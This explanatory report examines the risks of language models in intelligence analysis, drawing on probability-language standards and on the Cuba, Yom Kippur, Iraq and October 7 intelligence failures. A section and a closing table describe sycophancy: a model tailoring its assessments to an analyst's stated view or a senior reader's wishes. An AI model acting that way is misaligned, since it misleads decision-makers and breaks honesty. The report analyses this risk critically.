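# Risks of language model assistance in intelligence analysis and national security judgment

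## What do intelligence analysts produce, and what does a language model add?

Intelligence analysts turn information about foreign governments, armed groups and other actors into assessments for political leaders, diplomats and military commanders. In the last few years, intelligence agencies have begun using language models in this work. A language model is a computer system that learns from a very large body of text to produce text of its own; the chatbot ChatGPT runs on one. It can translate an intercepted letter, summarize a hundred reports in a page, or draft a president's briefing. It can also state a falsehood in fluent prose, agree with an analyst who is wrong, or give a different answer when someone rewords the question. These errors matter more here than in most office work because readers usually cannot check an assessment themselves and may move troops based on it.

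The United States publishes the standards its analysts work to, which makes its system the easiest one to examine from outside.

### From a question to finished intelligence

A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot walk round an enemy's missile sites. Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, therefore describes intelligence as a delegation: decision-makers hand their "senses and sense-making" to a service that can do both for them. (Martin is the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst.)

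The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* divides intelligence work into five steps. In planning and direction, officers list what they know about an issue and what they still need to find out. In collection, they gather information openly from foreign newspapers or secretly from recruited agents, intercepted messages and satellites. Processing turns this material into readable reports, and an older CIA page, *The Intelligence Cycle*, gives a translated document and a description of a satellite photograph as examples. In analysis and production, analysts fit the reports together and work out what is happening, why, what might come next and how it affects the country's interests. In dissemination, the finished analysis goes to the policymaker who asked for it.

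Analysts produce finished intelligence, which is a written or spoken assessment for a decision-maker, based on raw reports. The best-known American example is the President's Daily Brief. According to *How the IC Works*, the public guide to the US intelligence community (IC), finished intelligence often prompts new questions, which restart the intelligence cycle.

An intelligence assessment is seldom one person's work. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, produced *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) with an Australian partner after workshops in Washington and Canberra. The report describes two stages between drafting and publication. Other teams and agencies check that the draft reflects their current views, and then supervisors and editors review it, sometimes in several layers. The agency, or the whole intelligence community, issues the finished assessment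 under its own name.

Collection and analysis were never as separate as the intelligence cycle suggests, because anyone who decides which report to credit, and how heavily, is already analysing. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* is right about this, although the practitioners who wrote it build AI systems for analysis and would like to replace the cycle altogether, which gives them an interest in finding fault with it. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), a proposal from current and former CIA staff, goes further and recommends running collection, analysis and dissemination at the same time. The overlap matters for language models because agencies tend to give them the early, supposedly mechanical steps first.

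### Facts, estimates and the trouble with words

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, uses a briefing about an airfield to show how a fact differs from an estimate. The briefer points at a map and makes three statements. The first is that there is a new airfield at that location with a 10,000-foot runway. The second is that it is almost certainly a military airfield. The third is that the country could easily lengthen the runway and use the field as a base for its strategic forces, and that sooner or later it probably will.

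The first statement is as close to fact as intelligence gets, because a camera recorded the airfield. Somebody knows whether the field is military, but the briefer has to infer it from the parked aircraft and the layout of the buildings, and Kent puts the likelihood at about 90 per cent. Nobody yet knows whether the remark about the longer runway is right, since the foreign government may not have made up its mind. Both of the later statements are estimative judgments, meaning statements of how likely something is when it is not known for certain. Kent observed that the most important passages in intelligence writing contain far more of these judgments than facts, because states best guard what others most want to know about them.

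An estimate is useful only if readers understand the odds, and Kent learned by accident that they did not. In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence community's most authoritative kind of assessment, called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the questioner, who had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

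With a colleague, Max Foster, Kent drew up a chart that tied five phrases to numbers, from "almost certain" (93 per cent, give or take about 6) down to "almost certainly not" (7 per cent, give or take about 5). Some colleagues put it on the wall, others laughed, and a group Kent called the "poets" objected that it gave language a false precision. He gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary and settled for what he called guerrilla strategy. He conceded to the poets that a writer may choose a word with great care and the reader may still take only the general drift. Wark's survey, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found broad agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

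### The standards analysts work to

American agencies eventually adopted a fixed vocabulary as part of a wider set of rules. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces the rules to a 2004 law that Congress passed after the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, first issued them in 2007. The current text is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually cited as Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. ODNI has amended it since, but FAS's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no successor.

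ICD 203 has five analytic standards. Analysis must be objective, which includes being aware of one's own assumptions and considering contrary information. It must be independent of political considerations, so that nobody shapes a judgment to suit a policy. It must arrive in time to be of use, and draw on all the relevant information available. The fifth standard is that it must follow nine standards of analytic tradecraft, the craft of sourcing, arguing and testing an assessment:

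1. Describe how good and how credible the sources, data and methods are.
2. State how uncertain the main judgments are, and explain why.
3. Keep the reported information apart from the analyst's assumptions and judgments.
4. Consider other explanations and other possible outcomes.
5. Address what matters to the reader, and spell out the implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically, with the main message first and significant contrary evidence included.
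7. Explain whether the judgment differs from earlier ones, and what changed.
8. Be as accurate as possible, and do not dodge a hard call for fear of being wrong.
9. Use pictures, maps and charts where they make the point better than words.

The probability scale belongs to the second of these. Analysts who express a likelihood in words must take the words from one of two matching sets:

| Likelihood | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
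|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The scale leaves out 0 and 100 per cent because an estimate is never certain. Some of the bands are wider than ordinary speech would suggest. An event that analysts call "unlikely" may have more than a 40 per cent chance of happening, and a minister who takes the word to mean there is no need to worry has made the same mistake as Kent's questioner.

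Whether analysts have the percentages in mind when they write is another matter. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny share used the framework, and proposes four steps in place of seven. That is one person's recollection and not a count. The same writer says that analysts use "likely" and "unlikely" all the time, and both words are on the scale, so the complaint seems to be that people choose them by ear. If so, a language model that reads a stack of past assessments meets the words without the numbers that ought to stand behind them. (How well models handle such words themselves is a question for experiment.)

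Likelihood is how probable an event is. Confidence is how well supported a judgment of likelihood is, which depends on the number and reliability of the sources and on how well the analyst understands the subject. Either can be high without the other. Someone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that it has an even chance of landing heads. If a single untested agent reports that a cabinet has voted for war, analysts may judge an attack very likely but have low confidence in that judgment. ODNI therefore forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

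A clear judgment about Kent's airfield would be "Country A will likely lengthen the runway within a year." A separate sentence can then add that confidence is low because the judgment rests on the terrain and one overhead photograph. Putting likelihood and confidence in the same sentence muddles them, as in "We have high confidence that Country A will likely lengthen the runway within a year." One reader will take "high confidence" to mean the odds are closer to certainty, while another will take "likely" as a hedge on the confidence, so neither learns what the analyst thinks of the odds or the evidence.

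### How a language model works

A language model first learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the actual next token. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model has learned grammar, many facts, and the style of many kinds of document, including intelligence reports. This training favors true continuations over merely plausible ones only to the extent that the training text itself tends to be true. SCSP likewise traces invented statements to systems that predict sequences and have no mechanism for confirming accuracy.

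After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model is trained to predict those choices, and developers use its predictions to score the language model's answers, adjusting the model until it scores well. This makes the model far more helpful, but the score measures approval, and people sometimes approve of an answer because it is confident or agrees with them. Developers also train recent models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, but a judgment about whether a foreign leader will invade cannot be checked until later events show whether it was right.

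The prompt is the text a model receives when somebody uses it. It includes the user's question, any standing instructions from the agency or the software company, the earlier conversation, and any documents the user has pasted in. The model uses all of this text to predict its answer, so a stray adjective in the question can influence the answer, as the evidence can.

A trained model contains nothing about a report that arrived this morning. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which search software finds passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. SCSP expects this to improve answers and make wrong inferences less likely, and it lets an analyst go back to the documents. However, the model works only with what the search found. Retrieval also cannot do much for the last of Kent's three statements, because the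 foreign government has not yet decided and so no document contains the answer.

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as search, databases or email, to carry out several steps towards a goal. SCSP gives the example of an analyst who wants more data on a foreign military site. The agent would identify the gaps, send requests to the units that manage satellites and signals interception, and draft cables to the embassy. In 2024 SCSP treated this as a future possibility, but agents that work through long tasks are now ordinary products. Such an agent affects how analysts read the evidence, and its early choices also help determine what evidence anyone will have later.

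### Where a model can change a judgment

SCSP's workshop participants went through an analyst's day and found uses for language models at nearly every stage. Their remarks on weak reasoning describe the systems of 2023 and early 2024 and are now dated, but their account of the analyst's tasks is still accurate. A model can alter a judgment during any of these tasks, though the change would be easier to notice in some than in others.

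Translation looks the most mechanical, and mostly it is. SCSP lists it among the routine jobs that machines will take over first. But occasionally the meaning of an intercepted sentence depends on a single verb. Choosing "we will have to respond" rather than "we may have to respond" turns a worry into a plan, and an analyst who cannot read the original won't know that the other translation was possible.

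In triage, the sorting of incoming reports by importance, the stakes are higher and the model's influence is harder to detect. There is a good case for using a model here. SCSP suggests that it could weigh masses of material without cherry-picking to suit an existing view, and could surface the one report that contradicts the accepted line. Practitioners at the workshops were concerned that analysts build expertise partly by reading loosely relevant material, and that filtering it out also removes unexpected connections. A report that the model ranks 400th is in effect lost, and the finished assessment will look complete without it. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, an analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, makes a related argument about digital platforms in general, that they reshape how a judgment forms through pressures that "rarely manifest as immediate error".

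A summary can mix conclusions with facts. McMahon, a US intelligence analyst, gives a hypothetical surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over at the side of the road. If a model condenses this to "the suspect drove evasively", the summary includes a judgment about motive, since the suspect may have been lost or drunk. An analyst who sees only the summary will treat that judgment as an observation, a confusion the third tradecraft standard is meant to prevent. McMahon recommends that the tool describe the driving first, then state separately that it may indicate counter-surveillance, with a source for that claim.

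A language model's breadth helps most obviously in generating hypotheses. An analyst can ask for the ten most likely causes of unrest in a country and get them in seconds, and SCSP notes that the answers need only be plausible at this stage. The risk is that the list will be incomplete. Structured analytic techniques, the set procedures that analysts use to expose their own assumptions, often begin from such a list. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, for instance, the analyst tests each hypothesis on the list against the evidence to see which fits most consistently, so an explanation missing from the list is never tested. Analysts working without a model also miss hypotheses, so the risk depends on whether they draw up their own list before they see the model's.

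A model has the most direct influence when it drafts the key judgments, the few sentences at the top that busy readers read. It chooses the main message, the order of the arguments and the word from the probability scale. These choices are at least visible on the page, and an analyst who knows the evidence can contest them, but an analyst who also relied on a model for triage and summaries has much less basis for doing so.

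The last task a model can help with is checking a finished draft. Much of this help is harmless and useful, such as catching a sentence that mixes confidence with likelihood. But a model that tidies the prose can also change "roughly even chance" to "may well", which recreates Kent's problem through an edit that nobody thought of as analysis. SCSP's participants described human review as slow and inefficient, and thought time could be saved there. The practitioners among them also said that review exists to catch mistakes before they reach a policymaker. An agency that automates this reading to save time loses the professional editor, who may be the first person without deep knowledge of the subject to read the draft and can notice a leap in reasoning that the experts no longer see.

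ICD 203 offers only partial guidance on language models because, as McMahon points out, it does not explicitly address the role of technology in analysis. A separate ODNI directive, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does keep staff accountable for any analysis they make with AI tools. Analysts could treat the model as a method. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief would have them record the input data, the prompts, and their reasons for choosing a particular model. SCSP suggests that when nobody can explain an output, analysts could instead treat the model as a source and judge it by its track record, as they would a human agent. The comparison is strained because a track record is informative only while the source stays the same, and developers replace models every few months.

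### Four ways an answer can go wrong

Four terms describe the distortions that bear most on this work. The examples are invented.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to the user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy. If an analyst writes "I think this mobilisation is a bluff, what do you make of these reports?", a sycophantic model makes a case for a bluff that it would not have made if asked a neutral question about the same reports.

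Confabulation, often called hallucination, occurs when a model fluently states something false or unsupported. For example, a model asked to summarise five cables about a missile unit might include a deployment date that appears in none of them.

A framing effect is a change in an answer caused by wording, order or context that carries no evidence. For example, a model might give a 40 per cent chance that a country will attack, then give 75 per cent when the analyst asks for the chance that it will not attack.

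Hidden bias is a consistent slant in a model's outputs that the user did not ask for and cannot readily see. If a model rates one government's denials as more credible than its rival's when the evidence is equal, every assessment of a dispute between them will favor that government, though no single assessment will look wrong.

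## How have intelligence judgments gone wrong in the past?

Analysts misread adversaries, trusted false reports and deferred to superiors long before they had language models. Governments investigated the worst of these failures and published some of their findings, so outsiders can trace the reasoning from the raw reports to the wrong conclusion. Unlike the analysts, the investigators knew how events had turned out. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from the US inquiry into Iraq's weapons, acknowledges that hindsight is "an occupational hazard" of such work.

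### Cuba, 1962: a risk that Moscow would not take

In the summer of 1962, Soviet arms shipments to Cuba rose sharply, and US agencies had to judge what the arms were for. Their assessment of 19 September, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), judged that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. It recognized that the Soviet Union would gain a considerable military advantage by basing medium- and intermediate-range missiles on the island. But it considered a submarine base more likely, and it described either step as "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". Soviet crews were already installing the missiles, and an American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October.

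The estimate came from the board on which Sherman Kent had struggled with probability words a decade earlier. According to Kent's *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), the board had no report showing that Moscow had decided to send missiles. Observers on the ground supplied more than a thousand scraps of information in six months, enough to support or destroy almost any hypothesis, and aerial photographs kept proving the observers wrong. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight reports that might have pointed to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of them should have "stopped the clock", but none of those had arrived by 19 September.

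The estimators had no direct evidence, so they reasoned from precedent. They judged that Soviet leaders would not take such a risk, since those leaders had been cautious in earlier crises and must know how angry Americans were about a communist Cuba. "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake," Kent wrote.

Smith (2007) points out in *The Perils of Analysis* that nobody seems to have tested the assumption that Moscow understood American feeling. Khrushchev calculated that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles in Cuba were operational. Smith writes that the American estimators pictured the Soviet decision-maker as "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor". This error, assuming that an adversary thinks as we do, is usually called mirror imaging.

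Kent knew the danger and called seeing the world through the other side's eyes the first rule of estimating. He was scathing about one attempt to do this, in which an intelligence service set up a mock Kremlin staffed with its own officers and some former Communists. They soon gave every Soviet problem an impeccable Marxist solution that no actual Soviet leader would have taken seriously.

In a February 1963 report, printed in the CIA's *The Aftermath*, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board blamed the failure to foresee Soviet missiles in Cuba on thin coverage of the island, analysts' firm belief that Moscow would not take the risk, and a lack of imagination in appraising the few indicators they had. The board also noted that the drafters had warned in the body of the estimate that the missile possibility deserved careful examination, even though it ran counter to Soviet policy,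 but had left that warning out of the conclusions.

After 19 September, analysts held back some new reports because they had misunderstood an instruction. In May the Director of Central Intelligence, John McCone, had told CIA analysts to check refugees' and agents' reports against photographs wherever photographs could settle the matter. Analysts took this to mean they could publish nothing the photo interpreters had not verified. They kept news of the offensive build-up even out of the president's intelligence checklist, although McCone was one of the few senior officials who expected the missiles.

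Kent denied that a revised estimate would have changed much. He argued that the new reports justified softening "highly unlikely" and adding a sentence or two about the evidence, but that these changes would not have prompted anyone to take urgent action. He may well be right, but officials spent part of that September hesitating over U-2 flights, and they could have used a sentence flagging a new uncertainty.

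### Israel, 1973: an exercise like the earlier ones

Israeli military intelligence had a theory about when Egypt and Syria would go to war, which became known as "the conception". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, the theory had two parts: Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. It followed that there would be no war as long as Egypt lacked that air power.

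In the days before 6 October the intelligence branch received many warnings. The Egyptian and Syrian forces along the front lines were larger than ever before and deployed in an unprecedented way. Analysts explained the Syrian forces as defensive and the Egyptian ones as an exercise like those of earlier years, which was what Egypt wanted them to think. On Friday 5 October the analysts were becoming less confident, but they still called the probability of war "low" and even "lower than low". At about 4.30 the next morning the Director of Military Intelligence, Eliyahu Zeira, warned of an attack at 18.00, but it began at about 14.00.

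The theory did further damage because other people relied on it in their planning. Zeira had assured the army that he would always give enough warning for an orderly call-up of the reserves, and commanders had no detailed plan for holding off both enemies without them. The commission found no grounds for this assurance. It also found that Zeira had failed to use additional means of collection that might have produced important information. He may have seen little reason to look for more evidence because he was already sure of the answer.

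Arye Shalev, who ran the research department, testified, perhaps sincerely, that he had treated the conception flexibly and reassessed it from time to time. The commissioners compared his testimony with his department's documents and found that his evaluations had never departed from the conception.

No one outside the department had the standing to correct it either, because no other body in the country evaluated intelligence for the cabinet. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that an officer in military intelligence was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack. The commission held Zeira and Shalev mainly responsible for the mistaken evaluations and recommended dismissing the chief of staff, David Elazar. It cleared the Defence Minister of direct responsibility because he had followed the advice he received.

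Some Israelis doubt this account. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* traces the idea of a fatal conception to the commissioners themselves and notes that planners need working assumptions. That is true, but the commission's complaint was that this assumption had become obsolete and the people in charge of it did not notice.

### Iraq, 2002: a hypothesis that hardened

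In October 2002 the US intelligence community told policymakers that Iraq had biological weapons, had resumed making chemical ones and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones and no attempt since 1991 to revive the nuclear programme.

The analysts had very little information about Iraq's current programmes, so they began with its past conduct. Iraq had used chemical weapons and deceived international inspectors, and before 1991 it had come much closer to a nuclear bomb than US agencies had realised. The WMD Commission thought it reasonable to suppose that such a government still had hidden weapons. But it criticised the analysts for letting this hypothesis become a presumption, until they in effect required proof that Iraq had no weapons.

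Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies took them to be parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the new tubes were also for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The CIA also told a senior policymaker that years of fruitless searches for the mobile laboratories in which Iraq supposedly made germ weapons "indicate they are well hidden". If analysts treat a failed search as evidence of good hiding, no search can show them that the laboratories do not exist.

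The biological case depended almost entirely on an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who told a foreign intelligence service about the mobile laboratories. That service would not let the Americans question him, but it passed its notes to the US Defense Department's human intelligence service, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Officers there did not try to check his reliability, because they saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought that validation was the analysts' job. The analysts found his account detailed and technically plausible, but a well-informed liar could have given an account that was equally so.

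The assessments became steadily firmer while their main source remained the same:

- In December 2000, analysts wrote that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" Iraq had produced biological agents, and that they could not confirm it.
- In October 2001, they judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents.
- In September 2002, the Director of Central Intelligence, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq could produce them in mobile units.
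- In October 2002, the estimate gave "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons.

The drafters attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. Three people besides Curveball had described the laboratories, in one report each, but the Defense Department had warned in a May 2002 notice that one of the three was a fabricator. The department did not withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The drafters also described Curveball as "credible", apparently meaning only that his claims were technically plausible, but few readers outside the agencies would have understood the word that way.

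Analysts set aside several warnings. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball's trailers supposedly took, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. A CIA division chief recalled that a representative of the foreign service told him over lunch in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that other reporting supported the case and could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

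Circular reporting, in which a single claim arrives by several routes and is mistaken for independent confirmation, made the evidence look even broader. The commission found that repeated daily articles in the President's Daily Brief seemed to confirm one another even when every report came from the same source. A policymaker's follow-up question could prompt another article. Allied services also exchanged intelligence without saying where it came from, so one service could not tell whether another's agreement was independent.

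In the chemical case, analysts built judgments on earlier judgments. They treated a certain tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. They relied largely on that sign to infer that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002, and largely on that inference to conclude that it had resumed production and held as much as 500 metric tons. They did not carry the uncertainty in each step forward to the next. If, for illustration, each of the three steps had a 70 per cent chance of being right given the one before, the chance that all three were right would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. On the ICD 203 scale, each step would be "likely" but the conclusion would be "unlikely" unless other evidence supported it.

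Confidence about one type of weapon also spread to another. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, an analyst told the commission that Curveball's claims about biological weapons "pushed" the chemical weapons experts towards more aggressive judgments, although he claimed no knowledge of chemical weapons.

Editing removed further signs of doubt. Staff were preparing an unclassified paper alongside the secret estimate, and they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the key judgments while making the two consistent. The phrase "most agencies believe" also hid from readers that two agencies agreed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme but rejected each other's reasoning. The CIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes as evidence. The Department of Energy, which had the nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were not for centrifuges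 and based its conclusion on other activity.

The most disputed question is whether the assessment was politicised, meaning bent towards what policymakers wanted. The commission found no evidence that it was, and analysts all denied changing a judgment under pressure. But they worked at a time when war seemed inevitable, and some sensed that challenges to the accepted view would be unwelcome. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) drew attention to two CIA analysts who lost their positions after questioning Curveball. The commission describes their cases only after giving its finding on politicisation. One of the analysts reported doubts from Iraq in the summer and autumn of 2003, too late to have affected the estimate. The episode is therefore better evidence of how the CIA treated dissent than of what caused the mistake.

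### Israel, 2023: a plan that analysts had read

Later heads of Israeli military intelligence studied the Agranat report as a cautionary tale. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* reports that Aviv Kochavi, while he held the post, wrote in a newspaper about the danger of working without "the constant presence of doubt and apprehension". Kochavi later commanded the army and retired about nine months before Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, surprised Israel on 7 October 2023. The thousands of attackers it led into southern Israel killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages.

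Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in the New York Times in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan for the October 7 attack more than a year before it happened. The document, which was about 40 pages long and which the Israelis called Jericho Wall, described a rocket barrage, drones to knock out cameras and automated guns along the border, and a mass assault on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. Officers judged that Hamas could not carry out such an attack. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, warned that a day-long Hamas exercise closely resembled the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

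Before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, most Israeli officials believed that earlier fighting had deterred the group and that its leaders now wanted quiet and economic relief. The night before the attack, dozens of phones in Gaza began using Israeli SIM cards. Officers found this troubling but not decisive, because it had happened before without an attack. In February 2025, the Israeli military published findings from inquiries into its own conduct. It blamed a view of Hamas that officers had held for years without seriously challenging it, and defences that relied on intelligence to give warning. The inquiries did not examine the government's policy towards Hamas.

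### Why experts hold on to a first hypothesis

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), by the veteran CIA officer Richards Heuer, gives the best-known explanation of why intelligence judgments go wrong. Heuer describes a mindset as the set of expectations through which an expert reads new information. Analysts need mindsets to get through a day's reports, but mindsets form quickly and change slowly because people fit each new item into the picture they already have. Contrary evidence tends to arrive in small pieces, so an analyst can explain away each one without considering them together.

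Heuer drew on an experiment in which people watched blurred photographs gradually come into focus. Those who started with a worse blur needed a clearer picture before they recognised the subject, apparently because they had made early guesses and clung to them. An analyst who follows a crisis from its first confused reports is in much the same position, and a newcomer may notice a change in the situation sooner.

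Extra information does not reliably make judgments more accurate. In another study that Heuer describes, experienced racing handicappers predicted the results of horse races using 5 pieces of information, then 10, 20 and 40. Their accuracy stayed about the same, but they grew more confident.

People also tend to look for evidence that fits their hypothesis, even though it may fit another equally well. Heuer calls evidence that helps to separate hypotheses "diagnostic". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of war is 10 per cent and that troops always mass at the border before a war. If they also mass there for exercises in nine peaceful autumns out of ten, seeing them raises the chance of war only to 11 per cent. If a deployment of this size would occur in only one peaceful autumn out of ten, seeing it raises the chance to 53 per cent. In 1973, Israeli analysts treated an unprecedented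 deployment as if it were the ordinary kind.

Heuer's remedy was the analysis of competing hypotheses, with the stress on trying to refute each one instead of gathering support for a favourite. (Researchers have since tested how well it works.)

### How much could better procedure have changed?

The political scientist Richard Betts doubted that reforms could prevent such failures. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) he argued that every remedy brings on other errors. People soon stop listening to analysts who always warn of the worst. Israel partly mobilised against an Egyptian build-up in May 1973, over Zeira's objections, and no attack came, which made the next alarm harder to believe. Dissent from an official devil's advocate becomes a ritual that colleagues learn to ignore. Leaders who receive several competing assessments may choose the one they like best. Betts also thought that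 decision-makers, who often disregard good warnings, cause more of the failures than analysts do.

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, agreed in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the analysts had worked badly on Iraq, but he argued that better analysts would have reached the same judgment with less confidence. Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspectors even though this did his country enormous harm, and the most plausible explanation in 2002 was that he had something to hide. Jervis also defended judging a report partly by how well it fits what is already known. The analysts' mistake was to believe Curveball because his story fitted their view and then to count his story as further support for that view.

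On Iraq, Jervis and the commission are closer than they first appear. The commissioners wrote that the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know. This is a much weaker criticism than saying they should have got the answer right. Much the same is true of Cuba. Analysts writing an honest estimate in mid-September could hardly have predicted the missiles, but they could have kept the warning in its conclusions. The two Israeli cases give Betts and Jervis less support, because the analysts had strong evidence and explained it away.

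### Old errors and new tools

Some of these mistakes look easy for a machine to catch. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The CIA did not examine them properly for months. The documents cited an out-of-date law and mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. A language model with a calendar could have flagged the date in seconds.

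Language models would make other mistakes easier. If an agency instructs a model to leave unverified reports out of its summaries, the model may apply the rule as literally as the CIA's analysts applied McCone's, and to far more reports. A model asked to play a foreign leader may, like the mock Kremlin, give fluent, typical answers that reveal little about that particular leader. A model has no career to lose by dissenting, but an officer would still have had to take its dissent to Zeira.

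The pairings in the table are inferences from the historical cases. None of the inquiries tested a language model, and experiments on how models behave are separate evidence.

| Error | Historical case | How a model could repeat it | What a model might have done better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on a first view | Israeli analysts read the deployments of 1973 as an exercise | It takes the analyst's theory from the prompt and interprets each new report to fit | Keep the discarded hypothesis in view and test it daily against all the reports together |
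| Lost caveats | "A single source suggests" became "has" in the Iraq assessments | It summarises earlier summaries and drops the doubts | Compare successive drafts and flag wording that grows firmer without new evidence |
| Circular reporting | Many reports on Iraq came from Curveball alone | It treats several retrieved documents that repeat one claim as separate support | Trace each claim to its origin and count sources instead of reports |
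| Assuming the adversary thinks as we do | US estimators thought Khrushchev would see the risk in Cuba as they did | It gives the adversary the reasoning most common in its training text | List what the estimate assumes Moscow knows and fears, with the evidence for each assumption |
| Pressure from above | An Israeli officer received a reprimand for a correct warning | It infers the wanted answer from the question and supplies it | Draft the strongest contrary case whenever an assessment goes to a senior reader |

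## Which agencies use language models for analysis, and under what rules?

Most of what outsiders know about intelligence agencies' use of language models comes from officials' speeches. In these speeches, officials tend not to distinguish between tools that analysts use every day, tools that a few people are testing, and tools that are only planned. American officials have disclosed the most, but even they seldom name a model or describe a task in enough detail for outsiders to judge the results.

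### The CIA

In May 2024, Fortune (2024) published an interview with Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer. The interviewer knew of only one language model in large-scale use at the agency, Osiris. The CIA had built it for the whole intelligence community to use on open-source information, meaning material that anyone can lawfully obtain. Mulchandani compared a model that confabulates to a drunk friend in a bar, whose remarks can push a listener out of familiar ways of thinking. He liked such systems for creative work but would not yet use them for work like designing an airplane, where "close enough" is not good enough. Intelligence analysis includes both creative work, such as coming up with unusual ideas, and work that must be exact, such as counting missile launchers.

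The CIA's plans have since grown a good deal. Michael Ellis, the deputy director, described them at an SCSP event in Washington on 9 April 2026. He said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Politico's report of the speech, reposted as Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), says the CIA "tested" these projects and gives translation and processing large datasets as examples. The figure therefore covers many kinds of AI and does not show how many analysts use a language model.

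Ellis said that within a couple of years every CIA analytic platform would have built-in "AI co-workers", a classified version of the generative AI that the public uses. They would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards, test conclusions and flag trends in incoming material. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said. Comparing drafts with the standards is reasonably consistent with that promise, but drafting key judgments is harder to reconcile with it, because an analyst who edits a model's draft starts from choices already made.

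Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents and treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), by an enthusiastic technologist who attended the speech, reports that automated agents already scan incoming data for things people would miss. Defense One's reporter described such triage as a future use, which is the safer reading until the CIA confirms that it has begun.

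Ellis also announced that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Some outlets made the claim stronger when they repeated it. Defense One used the word "generate", while Politico called the report "autonomous". Eight days after the speech, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as written "without human involvement", then softened this further down to "may be the first". Somebody presumably gave the system its task and its material. None of these accounts identifies the report's subject, its readers, or who checked it before it went out.

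"Report" is also ambiguous here. Legal Tech Monitor calls the event a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs foreign agents. If that is right, the AI may have produced a raw report rather than finished intelligence. Raw reports can do great harm, as Curveball's did, but putting an agent's words into the standard format is a much smaller job for a model than estimating whether a government will go to war. One attendee's remark is not enough evidence to tell which of these the CIA's system did.

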